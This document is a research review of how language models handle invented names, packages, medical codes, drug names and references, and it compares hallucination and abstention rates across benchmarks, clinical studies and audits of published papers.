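Llama 3.1 8B abstained almost as often on real names as on invented ones, so its excellent result on invented names is misleading by itself. GPT-4o accepted far more invented names but distinguished them from real ones much better. The difference between a model's abstention rates on the two groups is only a rough measure, because the Wikipedia questions ask for precise facts, and a model that lacks a fact is right to abstain.

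Jung and Gonen likewise found that the models with the lowest hallucination rates, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also abstained more often on common real concepts.

The acceptance rate also varied with the type of invented name. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed species and medicine names but only 19% of the business, event and product names. A mixed species name may contain a real genus, about which the model can write something true, while an invented café's name offers little such information.

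### Size, reasoning and specialist training

In the Qwen 3 family, larger models generally did better on PhantomBench up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion-parameter model did worse. It gave a location for 43% of the invented entities, compared with 16% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 33% for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

Llama showed a similar rise. Llama 3.3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for Llama 3.1 8B. However, these models differ in version as well as size. In HalluLens, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 41% of the invented names, while Llama 3.1 70B accepted only 24%. Differences in training may therefore explain much of the apparent effect of size.

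Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models had higher rates than other models, but they did not compare the same model with reasoning on and off. They did test GPT-OSS 20B at two reasoning levels, and on questions about where a term came from, its rate was 73% at the low level and 44% at the medium level. The improvement is hard to interpret because the rate covers only finished answers, and at the medium level the model finished only 25% of its answers to these questions before reaching the length limit.

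Specialised models might be expected to know which terms their field uses. Jung and Gonen compared three with general models, averaging over the four basic questions:

| Field of the invented terms | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B, 90% | MedGemma 4B, 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B, 67% | BioMistral 7B, 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B, 64% | SaulLM 7B, 90% |

Specialisation nearly halved the rate for MedGemma and raised it for the other two. Training on a field's texts could make the field's vocabulary more familiar to a model without teaching it to abstain on unknown terms. That would explain the two increases, but three pairs of small models are too few to test the idea.

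### Invented names as a stand-in for rare ones

Few users ask about things that do not exist, so testing models on invented names would be more useful if the results also predicted how models handle rare real things. To check whether they do, Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented concepts, rare concepts (which appear at most 15 times in Dolma) and common ones (at least 500 times). Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare concepts and 0.31 with those for common ones.

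Models also abstained on invented and rare concepts in similar ways. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types, such as expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user meant something else. In the median model, 9% of the abstentions on invented concepts would have to change type to match the mix of types for rare concepts, compared with 43% to match the mix for common ones. These results fit Brzezinka's finding that the internal activity of Bielik models distinguished famous athletes from obscure ones about as well as it distinguished famous athletes from invented ones.

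The correlation shows that combinations of model and question type with more abstention on invented names also tend to have more on rare ones. Jung and Gonen did not check the answers about rare things, so the correlation does not show how many of them are wrong. Abstaining is always right for an invented disease, but a model that abstains on a rare real one may be withholding a correct answer.

Another limitation is that two human raters found the invented entities less specific than rare real ones (2.6 versus 3.6 out of 5 on average), though they found no clear difference for terms. Models were somewhat more likely to describe an invented concept if its name looked plausible, so they would probably describe more convincing inventions more often.

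### Items that exist and abstentions that contain errors

A name missing from Dolma may still exist, especially if someone coined it after 2023, when the collection ends. Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check 2,260 of their items, and it classified 104 (4.6%) as existing. Another 156 had a close variant in Dolma. Excluding either group barely changed the results.

Sometimes a model answers about a different term without saying so. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", one described the death-inducing signaling complex, which is real. The description may be true, but a user could easily miss the switch. A model may also correct the spelling, as with "constantflow element" and "constant flow element", and then the error is in the benchmark, which treats the term as invented. Jung and Gonen found 327 responses that used a slightly different name that appears in Dolma.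 Counting them all as abstentions would lower the hallucination rate by an average of only 0.45 percentage points. The researchers could not reliably count substitutions of less similar names.

The rate also misses errors in responses that count as abstentions. Asked about an invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B answered that no such event seemed to be well documented, then added a false story about a Delta plane grounded by a train derailment near Atlanta's airport. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Of these 23, 11 (17% of the 64) contained false or invented information.

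### Fictional packages in a coding request

When models chose packages themselves in Churilov's test, only about 4–5% of their package mentions were invented names. The risk is much higher when the user supplies the invented name. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 impossible programming requests. Some named a package or software feature that does not exist, and others asked for something mathematically impossible. The researchers also wrote 91 similar requests that were possible.

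One request mentioned "dotenv-vault-lite", a fictional JavaScript package, and 16 of the 17 models responded as if it existed. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

| Type of invented or misspelled name | Share of responses that used it as real |
|---|---|
| JavaScript package (npm) | 94% |
| Rust package | 87% |
| C header file | 76% |
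| Python package (PyPI) | 63% |
| Go module | 63% |
| Java package or module | 33% |
| Misspelled name of a real package | 14% |

Dasu and colleagues conclude that models reject requests that look suspicious and accept those that look ordinary. But the low rate for misspellings may have a simpler explanation. A model can replace a misspelled name with the familiar correct one, which counts as a right answer, but it can't do this for a fictional package because no correct spelling exists.

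The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that could be fulfilled, so general reluctance to answer cannot explain the differences between them, although it can in HalluLens. Larger models improved much more on mathematical and logical impossibilities than on invented names. From the smallest models to the largest, the error rate fell from 84% to 32% on impossibilities and from 88% to 61% on invented packages and features. For JavaScript and Rust packages, it was still 85% in the largest models. A model can learn a general rule about what is impossible, but no rule determines which package names are registered, just as none determines people's birthdays.

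MiniMax-M3, a reasoning model with 428 billion parameters, did better, with a rate of 50% on JavaScript and Rust packages. However, it used up its output limit without answering 28 of the 361 requests, including eight that were possible.

In 19% of all errors, the model warned that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. This resembles the uncertainty that Sathyanathan and colleagues found in the reasoning behind wrong answers. A coding tool could use such warnings to check the name before showing the code, but 66% of the errors came with no warning.

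The wording of a request also seemed to matter. The error rate was 64% for requests presented as examples for internal documentation and 43% for those presented as coming from someone learning the language. Each request had only one wording, so part of this gap may come from differences in what they asked for.

### Web search and newer models

Web search should make invented names easier to catch, because finding nothing is evidence against them. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often led commercial chatbots to abstain, but they did not measure how much it helped. Their check for existing items allows a rough comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using search, accepted about 5% of the items on which it gave a verdict, down from about 7% of the same set when it was asked without search whether they existed. The true benefit could be larger, because some of the 5% may really exist and the instructions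 may have differed. The comparison also leaves out questions about meaning, where models made far more errors.

Search helps less with rare things that do exist, since a few matching pages may not answer the question. Jung and Gonen add that search may work less well in languages other than English, and that some organisations cannot send queries to the web for privacy or security reasons.

Newer models do not always do better. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in PhantomBench, had an average rate of 22% on terms and 20% on entities across the four questions, compared with 17% and 15% for its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

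None of these studies tried invented names on the strongest models of late 2026, but related tests give some indication of how such models might respond. Arena, a platform that ranks models, describes BullshitBench v2, which puts 100 nonsense questions to more than 80 models. Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models challenged the questions far more often than models from other companies, though one of the three judges was a Claude model and could have favoured Claude's answers. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025, and Claude models began to reject more than 70% towards the end of that year. Arena concludes that developers can train this ability and that it does not simply come with size or reasoning. The differences between Llama versions of the same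 size fit this view.

*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, scored 80.0% for honesty on Anthropic's own test of false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The gain was small, even though Mythos Preview also answered many more factual questions correctly.

Results on real facts suggest that models that know more do not necessarily abstain more often. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on a test by Artificial Analysis, but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have abstained. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. The same willingness to answer could only produce errors on a question about an invented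 name.

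## Wrong terms and codes in medicine

Hospitals record diagnoses and procedures with codes from standard lists, so that staff and software elsewhere can read the record. In SNOMED CT, for example, 233604007 means pneumonia. Such numbers are hard for models to reproduce because nothing in the digits resembles the word. Software can easily check each code by looking it up, as it can with a package name.

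Born and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 68 hospital discharge summaries with about 24,000 labelled phrases. The models had to attach a SNOMED CT code to each medical phrase. A code counted as invented if it did not exist in the US release of March 2025. The researchers tried four set-ups, and the ranges in this table cover the three models:

| Set-up | The model's task | Invented, of all codes output | Invented, of distinct codes |
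|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases given | supply a code for each marked phrase | 13.6–19.3% | 34.5–52.5% |
| End to end | find the phrases, give their exact character positions, supply codes | 12.2–18.8% | 19.5–55.0% |
| Mention-based | find the phrases, say which occurrence each one is, supply codes | 10.9–17.8% | 24.9–34.5% |
| Retrieval | find the phrases, then choose among five codes from a search | 0–0.003% | 0–0.02% |

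The last two columns differ because real codes recur more often than invented ones. Suppose a model outputs 100 codes, in which 20 distinct real codes appear 85 times in total and 15 distinct invented codes appear once each. Invented codes are 15% of the output but 43% of the distinct codes (15 of 35). In Sonnet's end-to-end answers, a real code appeared on average about five times as often as an invented one.

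The study's text gives 52.5% as the highest share of distinct codes that were invented, but its results table lists 55.0% for Sonnet's end-to-end run. The introduction and conclusion use the higher figure and describe it as a share of the codes that models produce. Readers could easily conclude that more than half of Sonnet's output was invented, when the share was 19%.

Every model invented more codes when the phrases were marked in advance than in the mention-based set-up, even though marking them should make the task easier. One likely reason is that the prompt required a code for every marked phrase, while a model that picks its own phrases can skip the ones it has no code for.

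### Retired, foreign and fabricated codes

Some false codes were once correct. About 4% to 5% of the distinct codes produced without retrieval were retired codes, which SNOMED CT still lists but marks as inactive. Training text rarely shows which release a code comes from, so a model has little basis for telling old codes from current ones.

Other codes came from the extensions that countries and companies add to the international list. When given the phrases, Opus mixed in codes from Britain's National Health Service and the American company Kaiser Permanente. GPT-5.2 sometimes switched to LOINC, a separate list for laboratory tests and measurements. For "MCV", the average red blood cell volume, it sometimes gave the correct LOINC code and sometimes the code for tumour size.

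The count of invented codes seems to leave out retired codes and codes from other extensions. Amazon's medical coding tool produced both kinds, yet its invention rate in the study is zero. The share of codes that a US hospital could not use is therefore probably somewhat higher than the table shows.

Nearly all the invented codes could never have been valid, because their last digit was wrong. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, which a formula calculates from the others. The study reports in its conclusion that about a third of the erroneous codes were malformed, but its tables imply that 96% to 99% of the distinct invented codes were. A third is roughly the share of malformed codes among all the distinct codes that the models produced without retrieval.

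If models generated the digits at random, about one invented code in ten would have the right check digit. The actual share was so low that many of the invented codes may be real codes with one or two digits changed, which is the kind of error check digits are designed to catch. Such codes would resemble "Gabriel Lippard" more than the invented medal. Born and colleagues did not test this explanation.

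Born and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.04 between a concept's frequency in 100,000 discharge summaries and its rate of invented codes. The phrases that most often led to invented codes were everyday abbreviations from blood tests, such as MCV, RDW and WBC. Doctors write "MCV" constantly, but few documents print its SNOMED CT number beside it. The weak correlation therefore does not rule out a link between rarity and error, since the frequency of the number in training text might predict errors much better.

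### Retrieval and its low accuracy

In the retrieval set-up, the model first listed the phrases without codes. A search program then compared each phrase with the official names of the concepts and returned the five closest, and the model chose one. Even then, the two Claude models invented one code each.

Precision, the share of codes that matched the reference labels, was only 16–20%, compared with 68–72% in the mention-based set-up, where the models wrote codes from memory. The search probably caused much of this drop, because the model could not choose the right code if it was not among the five candidates. The search used only the phrase, without the rest of the note, and an abbreviation such as "Plt" may not resemble the official name of a platelet count. Born and colleagues did not try to tune the search, because their main interest was invented codes.

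Retrieval worked much better in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), which tested 33 models that chose primary care codes from search results. Invented codes almost disappeared there too, and 28 of the models had a best F1 score above 0.8. The primary care list is far shorter than SNOMED CT, so it has fewer similar concepts that could be confused.

The accuracy figures also depend on who wrote the labels. Born and most of his colleagues work for Emtelligent, a company that sells a competing coding system, and they used its software to relabel the test data. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed 13% of the new labels, including some valid ones. Emtelligent's system scored 90% on the remaining labels, compared with 78% for KIRI, an open-source program that looks phrases up in a dictionary. The researchers acknowledge that the relabelling favours their product and treat its score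 as an upper bound.

The relabelling could also turn a reasonable answer into an error. In one note, the label for sodium changed from a blood sodium measurement to a serum sodium measurement, so a model that gave the original code would now be marked wrong. The prompts also asked for substances and medications, which the reference labels leave out, so a correct code for an antibiotic could lower a model's precision.

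These problems hardly affect the rate of invented codes, because a code either is or is not in the release. The results may be out of date, since both companies have released newer models. In the first three set-ups, the models also could not look up codes, although a hospital could easily give them a way to do so.

### Errors in generated notes

A note about a patient's visit can contain errors even if it has no codes in it. Clinicians usually look for these errors by comparing the note with a recording, a transcript or the original record. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposed a classification for such errors that later studies have adopted. It classifies an error as major if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

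*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them, or about 190 sentences. They judged 44% of the hallucinations to be major. The omission rate was 3.45%.

If hallucinations occurred independently, 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. They probably cluster, which would lower the share of notes affected.

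*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* counts whole notes instead. The software listened to visits and drafted 356 notes, which reviewers rated for errors on a severity scale from 1 to 5:

| Problem | Notes affected | Severity 4 or 5 | Serious share of affected notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 | 11% |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 | 22% |
| Material included by accident | 33 (9.3%) | 5 | 15% |

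The top two severity levels mean a potentially serious or imminent risk of harm if nobody corrects the draft. Hallucinations were less common than omissions but more often serious, although the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* lists 19 hallucinations in results from a Japanese hospital. Eight were errors about diagnoses, of which four concerned the name of the disease and four the patient's other illnesses. Nine more concerned physical function, and two concerned cognition or mental state.

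The Japanese team rated 10 of the 19 as major, using Asgari and colleagues' criteria. Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with 5 of the 12 context errors. A fabricated diagnosis may well mislead a doctor more than a true one in the wrong context, but a few cases from a single hospital are not enough to show this.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 visits. Both models invented and omitted clinical details, but on average the errors had a low potential for harm. The average can be low even when a few errors are dangerous, so the share of serious errors is more useful for deciding how carefully to check a draft.

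Models can also get terms wrong when they only reword a note. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* examined notes that models had turned into plain language for patients, and found five categories of error, one of which covered abbreviations and terminology. Clinical abbreviations are short and often have several meanings, which may also help explain why they led to so many invented SNOMED CT codes.

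### A false term in the question

A model can also accept someone else's error. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one made-up laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. Doctors checked the cases, and six models then answered questions about them. An answer counted as a hallucination if it elaborated on the made-up detail.

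The planted details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. In one answer, a chatbot described the non-existent Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

Without a warning, the six models elaborated in 50% to 82% of cases. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not help significantly. A warning in the prompt did. The same group later ran a similar test on GPT-5, which they describe in Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), *New Model, Old Risks?*:

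| Model | Elaborated without a warning | Elaborated with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.7% |

GPT-5 accepted more false details than GPT-4o by default, but the warning helped it much more. It could evidently flag the terms as doubtful but usually did not without the warning. A warning might also make a model wrongly flag real but obscure tests. The first experiment cannot show how often that happens because every case contained a made-up detail.

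Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, planted a wider range of traps in medical conversations and in questions about case reports. Some were fictitious drugs, diseases or tests, and others were unsafe advice or outdated guidelines. The overall hallucination rate ranged from 29% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 59% for Qwen3 235B. In the conversations, fictitious entities and sources were among the traps that misled most models most often.

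The rate is the share of grading criteria that the answers failed, and some criteria have little to do with invention. For example, one question asked for a tumour's "CRHI", an index that does not exist. A good answer had to reject the index and also discuss the patient's kidney function, so a model that rejected it could still fail a criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the traps and DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers, and both were among the six models tested. These roles may have helped them, though Claude had the best overall score.

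How serious it is to accept a false term depends on what the term refers to. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which contained something fictitious. They found hallucinations in 89.8% of the 500 responses, mostly because of references they could not verify. Only 13.0% contained something that could change a treatment decision, such as a detailed account of a protocol that does not exist. Descriptions of fictitious appliances, which would mainly waste a clinician's time, appeared in 19.6%.

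The comparison between models also depends on the choice of rate. Rates ranged from 73% to 100% across models for any hallucination, but only from 10% to 16% for clinically important ones, where no two models differed reliably.

Clinically important errors made up 26.7% of responses to questions with a fictitious element and 1.8% of responses to the other questions. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rules, which could count a protocol as invented only if the question had supplied it. Allaf and Ozcan also assigned severity levels mostly by a rule based on the type of thing invented, so clinicians might rank individual answers differently.

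### Drug names that carry a meaning

Invented drug names are harder to judge because real drug names follow a system. Names ending in "-cillin" belong to penicillin-type antibiotics, and the World Health Organization standardises many such endings. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026, *What's in a Name?*) attached real endings to meaningless stems to make names such as "dimicillin". For comparison, they gave the same stems meaningless endings, as in "dimiglimto".

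Across ten models, real drug-name endings made models more likely to treat an invented drug as real and assign it to the matching class. As with "levamisole dermatitis", inferring a meaning from the name is sensible, but presenting dimicillin as an existing drug that treats particular infections is not. In open questions, two models with extra medical training, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT, accepted invented drugs most readily, often including even names like dimiglimto. BioMistral also did worse than its general counterpart on PhantomBench.

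Mo and colleagues then asked whether models also rely on the ending for real drugs. They measured the probability $p$ that a model gives to the correct definition of a drug's class, and calculated how much of it the ending alone provides:

$$\text{affix score}=\frac{p(\text{dimicillin})-p(\text{dimiglimto})}{p(\text{ampicillin})-p(\text{dimiglimto})} .$$

If the probabilities were 0.7 for dimicillin, 0.1 for dimiglimto and 0.9 for the real drug ampicillin, the score would be 0.75. The researchers averaged this score over ten invented variants per drug. They calculated similar scores for the stem and for the whole name, and classified each drug by whichever score was highest.

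Qwen2.5-7B depended mainly on the ending of the name for 206 of 653 real drugs and on the whole name for 157. It chose the correct definition about 93% of the time in both groups, so a test of drug classes would not reveal the difference. The difference matters for facts that vary within a class, such as doses, and the models sometimes attributed one drug's properties to another with the same ending. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 showed little sign of specific knowledge about 51–59% of the drugs and seemed to depend on the ending for another 12–18%.

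A name does not always need a familiar ending to be mistaken for a drug. Mo and colleagues cite *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that models have mistaken the names of Pokémon characters in medication lists for real drugs. The models may have treated the names as medicines because they appeared in those lists.

An invented term can reach users who never mention it. A team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that ChatGPT could give bixonimania as a possible explanation to people who described sore eyes and pink eyelids. The false name then comes from text the model has learned from or found, so warning the model to distrust the user's terms would not help.

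### What a lookup can reject

Software can reject an invented code before anyone sees it, and for most of the invented SNOMED CT codes it would need only the check digit. It cannot reject a real code attached to the wrong phrase. The results with the phrases given, partly calculated from Born and colleagues' figures, show how much would remain:

| Model | Code does not exist | Code exists but does not match the label | Code matches the label |
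|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | 55.9% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 41.1% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 41.9% | 38.8% |

Some codes in the middle column are close to the correct one, such as a code for blood sodium in place of serum sodium. Even so, using a lookup to remove every invented code from Opus's output would raise the share of matching codes only from 45% to 52%.

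Wrong but valid codes are easier to notice when software displays the official name beside each one. Anyone who sees "size of tumour" next to a red blood cell measurement will suspect a mistake. A plausible name in the wrong context is much harder to spot. When doctors tested GPT-5 on cancer cases in *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, it repeatedly recommended 4 mg of zoledronic acid every six months for three years. The drug exists, and doctors use that schedule for osteoporosis, but the schedule is not recognised in cancer care, where the usual interval is 3 to 12 weeks. Three of the four experts who rated the answers called this incorrect, and the fourth called it a hallucination.

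## Invented references in research papers and court filings

In 2026 tests, the rate at which models invent references when asked for them is often above 30%. The rate of invented references in published papers is much lower, below 1% in most collections, because authors pick many references themselves and throw out some of a model's bad suggestions.

### References on request

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by asking them for references in 40 areas of computer science. A program searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and counted the reference as invented if it found no title more than 90% similar. It counted half of the 332,000 references as invented. The researchers checked 400 of these by hand and confirmed that 392 were invented.

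| Model | Invented, overall | Search and reasoning off | Search and reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0% | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 94.9% | 95.3% | 94.6% |

The prompt required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and did not allow an empty list. A model that could cite only six real, suitable papers had to invent the rest, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

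The rate of invented references depends almost as much on the field as on the model. Averaged across models, it was 29% for computational linguistics and 80% for digital libraries. DeepSeek V3.1, the best model overall, invented 2.6% of its references in computer vision and 52.5% in a mixed category of other topics. The rate also rose with the year given in the reference, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. Most of the models came out during 2025, so their training data contained few papers from that year.

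Naser similarly found that models invented more references when asked for newer work. The ten models he tested invented 74% of their references when he asked for "recent and influential" work, compared with 55% for "seminal and foundational" work. Both figures are above his overall rate of 42%, so they must cover only some of his prompts. Rates for individual models ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor, Claude Haiku 3.5 (49%). The true rates are probably lower, because 71 of 75 references that narrowly missed his threshold for a match were real.

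Two models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, were included in both tests. DeepSeek beat Llama by 32 percentage points in Xu and colleagues' test but by only 5 in Naser's, which covered other fields and used other prompts and matching rules. Even the gap between two models therefore depends on the test.

Agreement between models is a useful clue that a reference is real. When at least three models in Naser's study gave the same reference, it was real 96% of the time. Xu and colleagues found that real references also recurred across repeated runs much more often than invented ones.

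*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4% for models without web search. The five models from 2026 got every detail right in 31.8% of their responses and made up the reference in 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it answered only about half the time, so about one in five of the references it gave was invented. Models also got details of real papers wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave as many verifiable references as Claude Opus 4.6 but named the right authors less than half as often.

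These rates are lower than the earliest ones. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* summarises six early studies, in which 51% of 732 references were fabricated. But newer models may also cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares 2025 and 2026 models from the same developers on mathematics questions, without internet access. The newer models gave far more references, so the number of fabricated references per response rose in every comparison, even where the fabricated share did not. One suggested explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that developers now train models to cite sources they find by searching, and the models keep citing without a search tool.

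All these tests depend on a failed search meaning that the reference is invented, which is often wrong. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), six models filled gaps in real papers where a citation belonged. About 30% of GPT-5.1's references and 60% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's had no match in a large database. Claude Opus 4.8 then searched the web for 100 of the unmatched titles from each model:

| Unmatched titles | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
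|---|---|---|
| Real, and the database search missed it | 21% | 3% |
| Real work under an inaccurate title | 51% | 24% |
| Fabricated | 28% | 73% |

By this check, GPT-5.1 fabricated about 8% of its references and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 44%. Most of the GPT-5.1 references that failed were real papers with garbled titles.

### Models that can search

Xu and colleagues found that switching on search and reasoning made little difference to how often most models invented references, and that GPT-5 invented them more often. This seems to contradict the idea that looking up papers helps a model invent fewer of them. However, they reached the models through a third-party service whose search setting may not have turned on the developers' own search tools.

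*Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* reports more encouraging results. No tool invented a cardiology reference when asked for up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh place and nine on one broad, emerging topic. This fits the earlier evidence that models make more errors when asked for more references than they can supply.

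*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined web addresses cited by ten search-equipped systems. The paper counted an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were invented by this measure, but the true rates may be lower because the archive lacks some real pages.

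Two of the systems were "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Together they invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the simpler systems. But Google's agent invented 13.3% of its addresses and supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' total, while OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%. The combined rate therefore mostly reflects Google's agent and is weak evidence about deep research in general.

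Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool to test addresses before finishing an answer. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of addresses, mostly because websites block automated visitors. The tool helped the small GPT-5-nano less because that model kept producing addresses the tool had already flagged.

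### Two audits of published papers

Two large audits from 2026 looked for invented references in published work, using different methods to identify them. The audit by Topaz and colleagues, published in *The Lancet*, covered about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from PubMed Central, a public archive, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026).

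Topaz and colleagues started with the identifiers in the references, which were DOIs (permanent codes for publications) and the numbers PubMed gives to biomedical articles. They looked up the work each identifier belonged to and compared it with the reference. If the two disagreed, they searched for the cited title in four databases, including Google Scholar. They counted a reference as fabricated only if none of them had the title and the case survived further filtering and manual checks.

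Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. The audit begins in January 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, so it has no baseline from before chatbots. Topaz and colleagues do not attribute every case to a language model, because dishonest authors or companies that sell fake papers could have made up some of the references.

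In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a baseline from before chatbots. They took 111 million references from PubMed Central and three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review). They searched for each title in two large databases, removed references to web pages and other non-academic sources, repaired badly extracted titles, and tried Google Scholar last.

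Some real references still have no match, for example because no database lists them. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not call any single reference invented. They estimate how far the unmatched share has risen above its level before chatbots, which was fairly stable until late 2022. In simplified form, the number of invented references in month $t$ is

$$H_t=n_t\,(u_t-u_0),$$

where $n_t$ is the number of references that month, $u_t$ the share without a match and $u_0$ the earlier share. Suppose 0.5% of references had no match before chatbots and 0.9% have none now. Of 100,000 new references, 900 have no match, and the estimate is that 400 of them are invented, though nobody can say which 400.

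| Collection | Fields | Estimated invented references, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | biomedicine, peer-reviewed | 0.27% |

The rates rose fastest from mid-2024. For 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references across the four collections. Their data end in August, so they projected the last four months. Almost two-thirds of the August estimate came from PubMed Central, where they examined a 10% sample.

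They consider the total a lower bound because they checked only titles. But the method works only if nothing else has raised the unmatched share since 2022. If authors now cite more very recent preprints that the databases have not yet listed, the estimate is too high.

Both audits cover PubMed Central, but Zhao and colleagues' rate of fabricated references is roughly 40 times the Lancet audit's. The Lancet audit found fabricated references in one paper in 458. Those papers had 1.4 fabricated references on average, and papers had about 50 references each, so its rate is about one fabricated reference in 16,000. Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% is about one in 370. The Lancet audit could check only the 77% of references with an identifier, and invented references may well lack one more often than real ones do. It also required evidence against each reference, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate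 includes anything that raised the unmatched share. The true rate could lie anywhere between the two.

Zhao and colleagues found that most affected papers contained only a few unmatched references among many real ones. This suggests that the problem comes from authors accepting some of a model's suggestions without checking them, rather than from a few wholly fake papers. Unmatched references were more common in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, and among authors with fewer earlier publications.

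Screening catches few of these references. The rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in papers that arXiv's moderators rejected as in papers they accepted, but an estimated 79% of the invented references still got through. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints that contained unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85% of those references remained in the published versions.

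### Errors from before chatbots

Xu and colleagues' own audit shows why a baseline is needed. They ran 2.2 million references from eight conferences on AI and computer security through their program, which flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants then spent a month checking the flagged references by hand. More than half were real, and another fifth were websites or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were 603 untraceable references and 136 real works cited with serious errors.

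In 2025, 1.61% of papers contained at least one of these bad references, up from an average of 0.89% for 2020 to 2024. More than half of the 2025 rate could therefore reflect older kinds of error. A paper from 2022, for example, cited a non-existent article on "Heimdallr", a supposed computer security system. A false title for a real paper on a method called AugMix appeared in 16 papers, probably because the "cite" button on a widely used website supplied it.

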